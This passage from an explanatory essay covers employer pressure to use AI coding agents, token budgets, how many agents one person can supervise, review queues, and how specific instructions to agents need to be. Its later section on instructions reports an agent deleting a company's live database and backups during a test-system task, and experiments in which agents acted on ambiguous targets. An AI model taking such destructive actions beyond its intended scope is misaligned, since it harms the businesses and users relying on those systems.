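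The American Bazaar reports that Uber urged employees to use AI as much as possible and ranked them on their use, then spent its whole annual AI budget in four months. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), it then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, though employees can exceed the limit with permission. The overspending doesn't prove that employees were wasting tokens because, as Willison (2026) points out, Uber would have set that budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

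Meta told about 6,000 employees in June that it was building a system to track token spending in real time and set limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). It plans to introduce budgets from 2027. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, had earlier called one engineer's heavy spending "easy money" and said there should be no limit. In a later memo, quoted in The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*, he wrote that token usage alone "is not a measure of impact of any kind".

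The new limits give people a reason not to waste tokens, and closing the leaderboards removed an incentive to do so, but neither change reduces how much work managers expect. A product manager at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told 桃晏昭 that her boss asks why she uses so little AI when her use is low, and what the company got for its money when it is high. People in that position have to produce more with each token, which could encourage them to write clearer specifications because failed attempts are expensive. But a tight budget could also discourage them from paying for a second agent to check the first one's work.

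In March 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, encouraged its staff to adopt agents. Wang Puzhong, who runs its core local business, later called this a detour. 桃晏昭 reports him as saying that 100,000 people were running 80,000 agents at a cost of about 10 million yuan a day, and that the agents' mistakes affected the company's operations. The mistakes gave Meituan a reason besides cost to reconsider. Wang's account is better evidence of harm than the rumour about Meta's outages, because he was admitting to a problem at his own company. It doesn't show whether people had checked the agents' work less or the mistakes were simply hard to catch.

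### Pressure without time to learn

Pressure to produce more can also stop people from learning to use AI well. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, call this the "productivity pressure paradox". Managers assume that people with AI tools should work faster, so they set tighter deadlines. Developers then have no time to learn which tasks the tools do well or how to write instructions for them. They go back to the methods they know, and the expected gains don't arrive. One participant called it a "chicken or egg problem", because getting better at prompting would save time but takes time first.

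The researchers interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that was strongly promoting AI. They formed 27 pairs based on records of how many days each person had used GitHub Copilot in April and May 2025. Both people in a pair had the same manager, role, seniority and main programming language, but one used Copilot much more than the other. The median was 33 days for frequent users and 5.5 for infrequent ones. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first, then asked the frequent user how they had dealt with the same obstacles.

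This design helps explain why two people in similar circumstances use AI differently. It is less suited to testing the paradox, because both members of each pair worked under the same manager and probably faced similar expectations. A direct test would compare teams with tight deadlines to teams with loose ones. The evidence for the paradox is that many participants described it, and the researchers say their interviews can't establish cause. The study also didn't count use of other AI tools, so some "infrequent" users may have used AI a lot.

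In these accounts, pressure made people delegate less, the opposite of what we would expect from the worry about idle agents. Ranking employees by token use could change that, because someone who would look bad for going back to manual work may keep delegating without having learned how to specify a task or where agents tend to go wrong. Miller and colleagues didn't study the two pressures together, but the combination seems likely to be worse for supervision than either alone.

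They mostly propose giving people time and examples, through "AI Fridays" without the usual deadlines, demonstrations on the team's own code, and one or two experts per team who have a tenth of their hours set aside to help others. In its memo, Shopify told staff that "learning is self-directed", according to Fortune (2025), though it also asked them to share what they learned and promised to dedicate time to AI in monthly business reviews. Coinbase held monthly sessions in which an employee who used AI well taught the rest of the company.

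### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to push people to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's ranking sounded unhealthy, but he told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Lütke argued in his memo that using AI well is a skill people learn by "using it a lot" (The American Bazaar, 2025). One participant in Miller and colleagues' study had given up on Copilot but decided to try it again after more encouragement from management.

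*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for Lütke's argument. At the company that wanted to double its output, pull requests barely changed when it announced the target, rose by about 12% once a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. An employer who gets reluctant people started may therefore see much larger gains months later. However, developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding also supports encouraging real practice rather than token use for its own sake, since an engineer who has an agent reread the documentation just to use more tokens learns very little.

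Executives' claims deserve more caution. Bosworth said his best engineer was 5 to 10 times more productive while spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens. Munis reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, but Nvidia makes money when companies use more AI. Neither executive showed that spending more on tokens caused engineers to produce more.

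It is unclear how common these targets are. Most of the documented cases are large technology companies, whose internal rankings attract reporters. Smaller firms have them too. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a spending leaderboard at Maxio, a software company with several hundred employees, on which the chief executive ranks near the top. A 2025 Google report put AI adoption in software development at 90%, but that figure includes people who use AI by choice.

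## How many agents can one person supervise properly?

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Information uses up people's attention, so they have to ignore more of it as the amount grows. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs roughly five or six minutes to read what an agent writes in one, though agents also spend time on other tasks, such as running tests.

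How many agents someone can supervise depends mainly on how much attention each task needs and how long the agent can work unattended.

### Attention as a budget

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims developed Simon's point into a theory called rational inattention. It assumes that people could find out almost anything, but that finding out takes effort, so they look into something only when a better decision is worth the effort. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the theory. In its standard form, a person chooses what to learn so as to maximise

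expected benefit of the decision − λ × information processed

where λ is the price of attention, and the information processed is the average fall in the person's uncertainty.

One of the review's examples is a manager who sets a price without knowing current market conditions. In a slightly simplified version, the attention she pays, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), is

attention = 1 − λ / (2 × stakes × uncertainty), or 0 if that is negative

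The supervisor gives more attention when a mistake would do more harm, or when she is less sure what she will find. Suppose she is giving half of her full attention and attention becomes twice as hard to spare, perhaps because she is much busier. The formula then puts her attention at zero, so she stops looking.

Confidence can have the same effect. In another of the review's examples, an employer who thinks well enough of a job applicant hires them without looking further. Likewise, a developer who strongly expects an agent's change to be fine would merge it without reading it, and she would be right to if her expectation was accurate. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that wrong beliefs can do more damage in this theory than in others, because they also distort what people pay attention to.

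The theory fits repeated decisions best, since people have had time to learn what is worth checking. Reviewing code is repetitive, but developers switch to new models every few months, so some of what they have learned about where agents go wrong may be out of date.

### How many agents a person can keep busy

Researchers in robotics worked on a similar problem two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to know how many robots one operator could run. They started with neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compared this with interaction effort, roughly the time an operator spends on a robot before leaving it alone again. While one robot works by itself, the operator can attend to others one after another, so

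fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that is working by itself in the meantime.

Suppose an agent works unattended for 20 minutes, and its user needs 2 minutes to describe each task and 15 to review it. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.) Fan-out is 20/17 + 1, or about 2.2, so she can keep two agents busy. To keep five busy, she can spend only 20/4, or 5, minutes on each task. If describing the task still takes 2, she has 3 minutes left for each review.

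*The Orchestration Tax is You* explains the same limit using Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits how much the whole job can speed up. Each task in this example takes 37 minutes, 17 of which need the user and can't run in parallel. So even with unlimited agents, she can finish tasks at most 37/17, or about 2.2, times as fast as with one.

A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean that more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that you can leave a robot alone for longer just by slowing it down. Similarly, if the agent took 40 minutes instead of 20, fan-out would rise to 3.4, but the user would still finish at most three or four tasks an hour. Greater autonomy can also take more effort to set up. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time but only accepts instructions in formal logic, which take so long to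 write that the operator is worse off.

Agents' failures can also be harder to notice than these robots' failures, which makes the formula too optimistic. The simple robot in the paper stops when it reaches a tree, and the operator can see that it has stopped. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on and deliver something that looks finished. The formula therefore gives the number of agents a person can keep busy, but she can supervise that many properly only if 15 minutes is long enough to find what is wrong.

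### The cost of switching

Each time an operator turns to a different robot, she has to choose which one to help, work out what is happening to it, decide what it should do and tell it. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out what is happening is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also expect this to get harder as the number of robots grows.

Even a little time spent switching between tasks matters in the worked example. If the user needs 3 minutes to remember what a task was about, her fan-out falls from 2.2 to 2. If she still keeps five agents busy, she has only 5 minutes per task, and she spends all of it remembering the task and describing the next one, which leaves no time for review.

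Developers report that switching between agent sessions is hard. One person Long and colleagues interviewed went back to an earlier session and couldn't remember what they had asked the agent to do. Of the 16 developers who later tested the researchers' tool, 14 had said beforehand that they found switching between sessions mentally taxing. In *Week 37*, Snijder (2026) describes looking at a screen full of agents and having to ask himself what he had been doing.

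Some of this is easy to fix. Snijder, head of AI at the Dutch company Info Support, gave each session a name and a colour, and says he now switches between two sessions in a second instead of searching for half a minute. But understanding a half-finished change again probably takes longer than finding the right window, and a label won't help much with that.

Choosing which agent to attend to is also a problem. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to a guard watching security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard may miss a fast intruder. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, the guard will see mostly waving trees on a windy night. Coding tools can alert users when an agent asks a question or finishes. These alerts help keep agents busy, but they don't show which finished task is most likely to be wrong.

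*The Orchestration Tax is You* recommends letting finished work pile up and reviewing it in one sitting, which should reduce interruptions. The agents are idle in the meantime, so people who dislike that will find this advice hardest to follow.

### What happens when a reviewer is nearly full

Someone who supervises only her own agents can't build up a very long queue, because each agent waits until she gets to it. But if she reviews pull requests for a whole team, the queue can keep growing because everyone else can keep sending them.

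Suppose this colleague can review four an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, pull requests arrive at random, the time each review takes varies randomly around 15 minutes, and the average time from arrival to finished review, in hours, is

1 / (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
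| 2 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 hours | 7 |
| 3.9 | 10 hours | 39 |

Going from 3 to 3.9 arrivals an hour is 30% more work, but each review takes ten times as long to come back. The reviewer still has about 12 free minutes in an eight-hour day, but she can't save them for when several pull requests arrive together. At four an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. These are long-run averages, so one busy afternoon wouldn't cause ten-hour delays, but a few busy weeks could.

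The model also shows why a busy reviewer would be tempted to hurry. If she cuts each review from 15 minutes to 12, she can do five an hour, and the average time at 3.9 arrivals an hour drops from 10 hours to 55 minutes. Her colleagues will notice the improvement at once, but any extra errors may take months to appear.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) adds those errors to the model. In its main example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the review and comes back as extra work. With that extra work included, a task takes 51 minutes of human time on average. The time is also much less predictable, since most tasks take half an hour and a few take far longer. This variation makes queues longer. When tasks arrive at half the rate people could handle by hand, each one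 waits about 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, compared with 33 minutes without AI.

The time saved on each task almost exactly makes up for the longer wait. Once tasks arrive at more than about 76% of the rate people could handle by hand, waits are shorter with AI. So AI can help an overloaded team keep up, but only if people spend less time reviewing drafts and dealing with missed errors than they would have spent doing the work themselves.

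### An hour of review, spread thinner

Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches the same fraction of the errors that remain. In a simple version of this, t minutes of review catch an error with probability

1 − exp(−t/10)

Five minutes catch 39% of errors, 15 minutes catch 78%, and no review is perfect.

Suppose a developer has an hour for review, and each task contains one error. If she spends 15 minutes on each of four tasks, she misses 0.9 errors on average. If she spends 5 minutes on each of 12, she misses 7.3, about eight times as many, because there are three times as many tasks and each error is 2.7 times as likely to get through. The ratio is the same if only one task in five contains an error. To go from four tasks to 12 without missing more errors in total, she would need agents that make about an eighth as many errors per task.

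According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), reviewers can properly review every output only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. Reviewing twelve tasks at 15 minutes each would take this developer three hours, but the developer has only one hour.

The factor of eight depends on the shape of the curve. If reviewers need several minutes to understand a change before they can find anything wrong with it, five-minute reviews are even worse. If no amount of reading would reveal some errors, the careful reviewer misses those too, and the gap is smaller.

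### When it makes sense to check less

The developer who spreads her hour over 12 tasks also finishes three times as many as the careful reviewer, or eight more. If one task in five contains an error, she lets through about 1.3 more errors. The extra tasks are worth it if an error does less than about six times as much harm as a finished task does good. That is probably true for a throwaway prototype, but a mistake in the log-in system could easily do more harm than that.

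This calculation goes wrong when someone else pays for the errors. If colleagues and customers bear three quarters of the cost, she still gains from spreading her attention thinly until an error costs about 25 times as much as a task is worth. Between 6 and 25 times, others lose more than she gains. Firms can make the same mistake. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look artificially cheap if a company counts the time its own team saves but ignores the work that errors create for customers, auditors or other teams.

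They also work out how long someone should spend on each change. The reviewer chooses the review time t that minimises

cost of a minute × t + cost of an error × chance of an error × exp(−t/10)

using the same curve as before. The solution is to skip any change whose chance of containing an error is below

10 × cost of a minute / cost of an error

and otherwise to keep reading until the remaining chance of an error has fallen to that level. The table shows what this implies if an error costs $500 in total.

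| Situation | Time on a change with a 5% risk | Time on a change with a 20% risk | Chance of an error left in the riskier change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, a minute costs $1 | 9 minutes | 23 minutes | 2% |
| Busy day, a minute costs $3 | None | 12 minutes | 6% |
| Quiet day, but the reviewer bears only $100 of the cost | None | 7 minutes | 10% |

On a busy day, each minute spent checking delays other work. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the reviewer's own checking adds to the queue, which in turn affects how much she should check. In one of their examples, riskier drafts become more common, which makes the queue longer. Although the reviewer in the model is neither lazy nor biased, her best response is to raise the risk level below which she leaves drafts unread from about 11% to 33%, so she checks less just as the work becomes riskier.

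The same formula helps distinguish the two explanations for a fall in checking. Suppose agents improve, and the chance of an error in the riskier change drops from 20% to 10%. On a quiet day, the best review time falls from 23 minutes to 16, but the chance that an error remains after review is still 2%. Better agents therefore justify less checking without making accepted work worse. But when a reviewer checks less because she is busy or because others would suffer the consequences of errors, more of the accepted work is faulty. The share of accepted work later found to be faulty is therefore more informative than review time alone, though it may take a long time to measure.

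### Why some work should get more attention

Giving every change the same amount of review time wastes attention. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes to check two changes. One has a 40% chance of containing an error and the other a 5% chance, and an error in either would do the same harm. If she spends 15 minutes on each, she misses about 10 errors in every 100 such pairs.

At that point, another minute on the riskier change would catch eight times as many errors as another minute on the safer one, because the riskier change started with eight times the risk and the same fraction remains in both. She would catch more errors in the same total time by moving minutes from the safer change to the riskier one until the remaining risk is equal, at about 25 minutes for the riskier change and 5 for the safer one. That split lets through about 6 errors per 100 pairs.

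If errors in some tasks would do more harm than in others, a supervisor should compare tasks by the risk of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, if an error in a payment system would do ten times as much harm as one in a prototype, a change to the payment system with a 5% risk of error deserves slightly more of her time than a prototype with a 40% risk.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using automatic rules for low-risk actions that are easy to undo and having people review actions that are unfamiliar, hard to reverse or likely to have a large effect. It also suggests adding known errors to the work people are asked to approve, to see whether they catch them.

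It is hard to know what is risky before reading it. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that an experienced reviewer can get some idea from a quick look, for instance by noticing missing calculations or unusual confidence. But they say that AI drafts can hide plausible-looking mistakes, and such mistakes make a dangerous change look safe. Attackers can also target the kinds of changes that they learn get little scrutiny. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random. This would also help with honest mistakes, since random checks are one of the few ways to find out that a supposedly safe kind of change isn't safe.

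### The limits people report

The fan-out formula gives a low number of agents when tasks are short and need careful review, and many practitioners have also settled on low numbers. Snijder once started six agents and says he got a fraction of six agents' work and spent an afternoon cleaning up. Part of the problem was his limited attention, but the agents had also been editing the same files. He now runs at most two and keeps their work separate.

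*Your parallel Agent limit* gives its author's limit as three or four agents. A typical session lasts two hours and has three tasks, each small enough to review in 30 minutes. If the reviews happen within the session, they take 90 minutes, and a fourth would leave no time for anything else. The essay also reports Willison's remark that after running four agents until 11am, you are worn out for the day. But the formula assumes people can keep up the same pace all day.

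In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, Khailo (2026) says he uses about four agents and that his output rose from 14,000 lines of code a month to more than 70,000. With eight agents, he says, he would produce only about 67,000. If he is right, the extra agents would reduce his output. The basic formula can't explain such a drop, but growing switching overhead can. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though.

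A survey by Boston Consulting Group found a similar pattern among 1,488 full-time US workers, who rated their own productivity on a five-point scale. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average ratings as 3.3 for people using one AI tool, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three and 3.7 for four or more. People with four or more tools still rated themselves about as highly as people with two, although Fortune (2026) wrote that productivity "plummeted" beyond three. The survey also counted tools rather than agents. A tool may be a chatbot, and someone can run ten agents in one tool. The survey is better evidence that supervision is tiring. According to The Decoder, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

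In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

One person can supervise more agents if each needs less attention. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) describes limiting himself to two agents in March and running up to a dozen by June. He credits the increase to agents that can finish a task alone and a screen that shows which one needs his attention. By the formula, if each task took 17 minutes of attention, a dozen agents would each have to work alone for about three hours. Duthu's agents probably take less than 17 minutes of his time per task, and some of the dozen are idle because he keeps finished sessions open until their code is in use.

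He says the number of agents no longer limits him. The limit is now how many need his attention within the same five minutes, which is almost never more than two. This is plausible, because if 12 agents each needed his attention for 3 minutes an hour at unrelated times, more than two would need it at once only about 2% of the time.

But Duthu admits to "making my teammates' review more expensive". In three weeks he got through about 30 small tasks, many of which had been waiting for a month, and he wonders whether some had been waiting because they weren't worth doing. He believes his team is faster overall, but isn't sure that its new review process, in which other agents check the code before a person does, catches what a careful human would. His employer, Mergify, sells tools for managing pull requests.

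In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes giving each of his projects an agent that starts and coordinates the others. He says the agents made more commits (saved sets of changes) to one of his apps in two weeks than he had made in five years. He now does much less of the coordination, but still describes himself as the bottleneck. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) reports on a team at Amazon's cloud business whose work has shifted towards planning and design. If 50 agents each worked alone for 20 minutes at a time, one person could give each task less than 25 seconds. Anyone with that many agents must be giving them much longer tasks, leaving most of them idle, or relying on something other than their own reading to check the results.

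The programmer Adam Tornhill wrote that running five agents feels more like juggling 50 tasks than five. In response, Martinelli (2026), in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, suggests making most decisions before an agent starts, so that it has fewer reasons to interrupt. This should raise the number of agents one person can supervise properly if a few extra minutes spent on instructions save more time than that on questions and corrections.

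None of these people measured how many errors they missed when supervising different numbers of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee with an acceptably low error rate, and that the answer probably depends on the goal and the field.

The closest thing to an experiment is Long and colleagues' test of their tool, which helps developers plan tasks and shows which agent needs their attention. Sixteen developers each worked on one small project with the tool and another without it, in varying order. With the tool, they ran 3.25 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.31 without it, and completed tasks 63% faster. They also said they would be comfortable supervising 4.0 agents with the tool and 2.56 without it. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that went wrong.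 The tasks lasted at most 20 minutes and didn't require anyone to review the code, so the higher numbers are for coordinating agents without having to check their work.

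## Do instructions become vaguer as people delegate more?

People who run more agents have to spend less time on each, and writing shorter instructions is an easy way to save time. But no published study appears to have measured whether people write worse instructions when they run more agents. Logs of real sessions show that developers often leave out important information, but they don't show that this got worse as developers delegated more.

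### One request written two ways

Suppose an online shop's orders page loads slowly because it lists every order at once. A developer could tell an agent:

> Add pagination to the orders page.

Or she could write:

> Customers with hundreds of orders wait too long for the orders page. Show 25 orders at a time, newest first, with numbered links to the other pages. Filters should search all orders, not just the ones on screen. Don't change the download button, which must still export everything. You're done when the page loads in under a second for our largest test account.

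With the first version, the agent has to decide how many orders to show, how customers reach the rest, what the filters and the download cover, and how fast the page needs to be. It can find some of the answers in the code and has to guess the others. For example, if the shop's other pages use numbered links, a good agent will probably use them here too.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of an agent guessing wrong about pagination. The developer wanted links to separate pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as you scroll. Our developer would notice this as soon as she opened the page, but she would then have to explain what she wanted, wait for the agent to rebuild it and review the new version. A download button that now exports only 25 orders would be worse, because the page would look right and, if she never thought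 about the download, she would have no reason to test it.

Tang and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a language model search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or complained about its work. They kept 16,118 of these breakdowns and attributed 15% to underspecified instructions and 36% to agents not following clear instructions. Better specifications would therefore have prevented only a minority of the breakdowns. These shares are rough, since the model couldn't determine the cause in 27% of cases, and two human experts labelling a sample agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The study also misses any of the agent's wrong guesses that the developer didn't notice or fixed by hand without comment.

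In about 90% of the breakdowns, the developer lost only effort and trust, but a missing limit can occasionally lead to serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task meant for the company's test system. Nothing in the instruction confined it to that system, and it deleted the live database and its backups.

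### Short instructions can be complete

A short instruction such as "Add pagination to the orders page" might be enough if a file of standing instructions already explained how the shop's lists, filters and downloads should work. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which agents could draw on a large store of such documents. Over 80% of the 2,801 prompts that people wrote in 283 sessions were 100 words or fewer. This fits the idea that stored context saves people from repeating explanations, but the study did not compare the project with similar work done without the documents.

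The companies that make coding agents also add instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that built-in instructions and tool descriptions can exceed 120,000 characters before the user types anything. That text covers how to edit files and what coding habits to follow, but it can't specify what this shop's download button should export.

People also normally leave the details of the code to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, on average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction that doesn't mention which files to change may therefore be adequate, but leaving out what the result should do is riskier.

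### What developers leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used a language model to categorise the contents of 718 real opening requests. The requests came from logs that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, had collected from developers who agreed to share them. In 88% of the requests, the developer stated the problem or the feature they wanted and little else. Only 5% included the information that turned out to matter most, which was the correct behaviour for a bug fix or the reason for a new feature.

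To test how much such omissions matter, the researchers took 381 programming tasks with long, detailed descriptions and cut each description down to what real users typically provide. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from about 47% to 40%.

Four of the models also attempted versions with particular details removed. For bug fixes, removing the description of the correct behaviour lowered success by 8 percentage points. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug, details of the computer setup and other extras made no consistent difference. For new features, leaving out the reason lowered success by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Casual wording did not measurably lower success.

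The length of an instruction is a poor guide to its quality. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, which is not especially short, yet most of them lacked the most useful information. A developer could cut the setup details from her instructions without making them worse, as long as she kept a sentence about what should happen.

This experiment gives little sign that more capable agents are better at working out what is missing. All seven models lost between 10% and 16% of their original success rate, and the strongest model lost more percentage points than the weakest. Kim and colleagues didn't test the leading models of the time, which may cope better, though even those models can't look up a preference that the developer has never written down.

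Programming experience doesn't seem to help much either. *Prompt Coach* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.11 between developers' years of experience and the quality of their prompts, as scored by a language model. Their prompts usually made the intention clear but tended to omit constraints, unusual cases and context. So people who have just started using agents may write incomplete specifications even without pressure.

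A vague first request may also be the start of a conversation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to AI assistants in their code editors. Developers tended to refine the task over several messages rather than specify it fully at the start. That can be sensible, since people often don't know exactly what they want until they see a first attempt. It works less well with several agents at once, because each refinement requires the person to come back, remember the task and reply. Someone who moves from one agent to five may therefore get worse results even if their instructions are no vaguer than before.

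### Do people who delegate more write less?

Anthropic's data mostly suggest that people who delegate more give more precise instructions, not vaguer ones. A typical prompt from a user rated as a novice at the task led Claude to take about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The rating depended partly on how precise the user's directions were, so experts tended to be more precise. However, Claude also did more between prompts when it made most of the planning decisions itself (about 16 actions, compared with 8 when the user kept control of the details). People evidently delegate a lot either by specifying the work well or by leaving the planning to the agent.

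Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the code, people typed more per line of finished code than in other sessions. This suggests that heavy delegation doesn't simply mean writing less. But the count includes every message in a session, so some of the extra typing was probably corrections that a better first instruction would have avoided.

Trends don't show instructions getting worse. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and this rate stayed fairly stable. In Tang and colleagues' study, the number of breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of breakdowns in which an agent misread what the developer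 wanted showed no clear trend, either in code editors or in command-line tools, which people tend to use for larger delegated jobs.

If developers had begun leaving out much more of what agents need, these figures should have got worse, unless better agents made up for it, as they may well have. The trends show that people weren't getting worse results, but people may still have been specifying tasks less carefully than before.

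These studies are also not fully independent, because Kim and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues and the two studies led by Tang used only two collections of public logs between them. Both collections come from developers willing to publish their conversations with AI, and about 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from the company that makes the logging tool. None of the studies compared how people wrote when running one agent with how they wrote when running several.

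### Developers who plan more

Park and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea and Carnegie Mellon University, provide the most direct evidence against the claim. They watched 19 developers each work with agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers combined the diagrams into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (sending the agent corrections), fixing things by hand, and updating files that agents will use again.

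Participants often kept revising the plan, sometimes with an agent's help, until they were satisfied enough to hand it over. One participant usually wrote down the situation, the criteria for success and what the agent should watch out for. Another said most corrections were needed because "I didn't communicate something".

The researchers then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit discussions, containing 12,912 comments, from mid-May to mid-August 2026. Many developers there described putting more effort into planning so that they would have less to do later. Their methods included:

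- listing the files an agent may change and the things it must leave alone
- writing a one-line definition of when the task is finished
- having an agent interview them about missing details
- asking a second model to criticise the plan before any work starts

Developers also put guidance they kept repeating into files and programs they could reuse. One kept a file of every mistake the agent had made, and another wrote a program to catch problems they were tired of pointing out in review. A developer with tools like these can write shorter instructions without leaving more unspecified.

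Some said that good plans gave them time to manage other agents. By this reasoning, people who run more agents have more reason to specify tasks well, because they won't be watching when an agent guesses wrong. The Microsoft researchers and interns who scoped their tasks before starting parallel sessions seem to have reasoned the same way.

But both samples favour careful people. The 19 participants had at least three years' experience and already used agents regularly. They also had to bring a task with a clearly defined goal, which ruled out anyone who hadn't yet worked out what they wanted. Being watched while thinking aloud may have made them more careful. The Reddit analysis started with 41,757 posts and selected the discussions with the most passages about supervision. That is a good way to collect methods, but it leaves out people who type a one-line instruction and don't supervise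 the work. The study shows that people can delegate a lot without becoming vague, but not how many do, and it didn't test whether more planning reduced later corrections.

### Asking instead of guessing

A vague instruction does less harm if the agent notices the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that ask a question, agents that state an assumption and continue, and agents that show no sign of noticing. A question interrupts the person but can prevent the agent from doing the wrong work. If the agent states its assumption, it can keep going and the reviewer knows where to look first. If the agent doesn't notice the gap, the reviewer has to find the agent's guess herself.

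Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic's own usage data suggest. Many turns need no question, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent should have asked.

Ji and colleagues tested this more directly, using tasks such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote each of 69 tasks in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in simulated systems without asking permission for each action. When the instruction identified the target exactly and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. This fell to 9% with the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" when several things fitted that description.

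A low score is unsurprising when the agent can't know which target the user means, but it is more worrying that the agents still acted in about 60% of those runs. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake could affect a shared or live system as when the damage would be contained. Vagueness about the action did less harm than vagueness about the target, so a hurried user should at least name the exact file, branch or server.

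How often an agent asked the user a question depended on the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2% of all runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44% when running in Claude Code. One small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex but only 11% in OpenCode, a rival tool. The researchers suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions. These models were smaller or older than the best available now, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

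Other experiments suggest that asking clarifying questions helps agents and that they can learn to do it. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), models were poor at telling vague programming tasks from clear ones, but getting answers from a user improved their results on vague tasks by up to 74%. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases overall. The overall figure matters because an agent that asks about everything would use up the time delegation is meant to save.

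An agent's questions also help only if someone answers them. A person with five agents may take a while to notice that one has stopped to ask something, or may approve whatever it suggests so that it will continue. An agent that asks all its questions before starting is easier to supervise, because the person is still thinking about the task.

### Minutes at the start or minutes later

Whether a careful instruction saves time depends on how long it takes to deal with a wrong guess. In another invented example, a developer can write a hasty instruction in 1 minute or a careful one in 5. The hasty one has a 50% chance of leading to an important wrong guess, and the careful one a 10% chance. For a change she means to keep, review takes 10 minutes, and a wrong guess adds 15 minutes for explaining the problem and reviewing the work again. For a prototype she will throw away, review takes 2 minutes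 and a wrong guess adds 3. The table shows the average time she spends writing, reviewing and dealing with wrong guesses.

| Task | Hasty instruction | Careful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change she will keep | 1 + 10 + 7.5 = 18.5 minutes | 5 + 10 + 1.5 = 16.5 minutes |
| Throwaway prototype | 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 minutes | 5 + 2 + 0.3 = 7.3 minutes |

More generally, extra time on the specification pays for itself if

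extra minutes writing < reduction in the chance of a wrong guess × minutes a wrong guess costs

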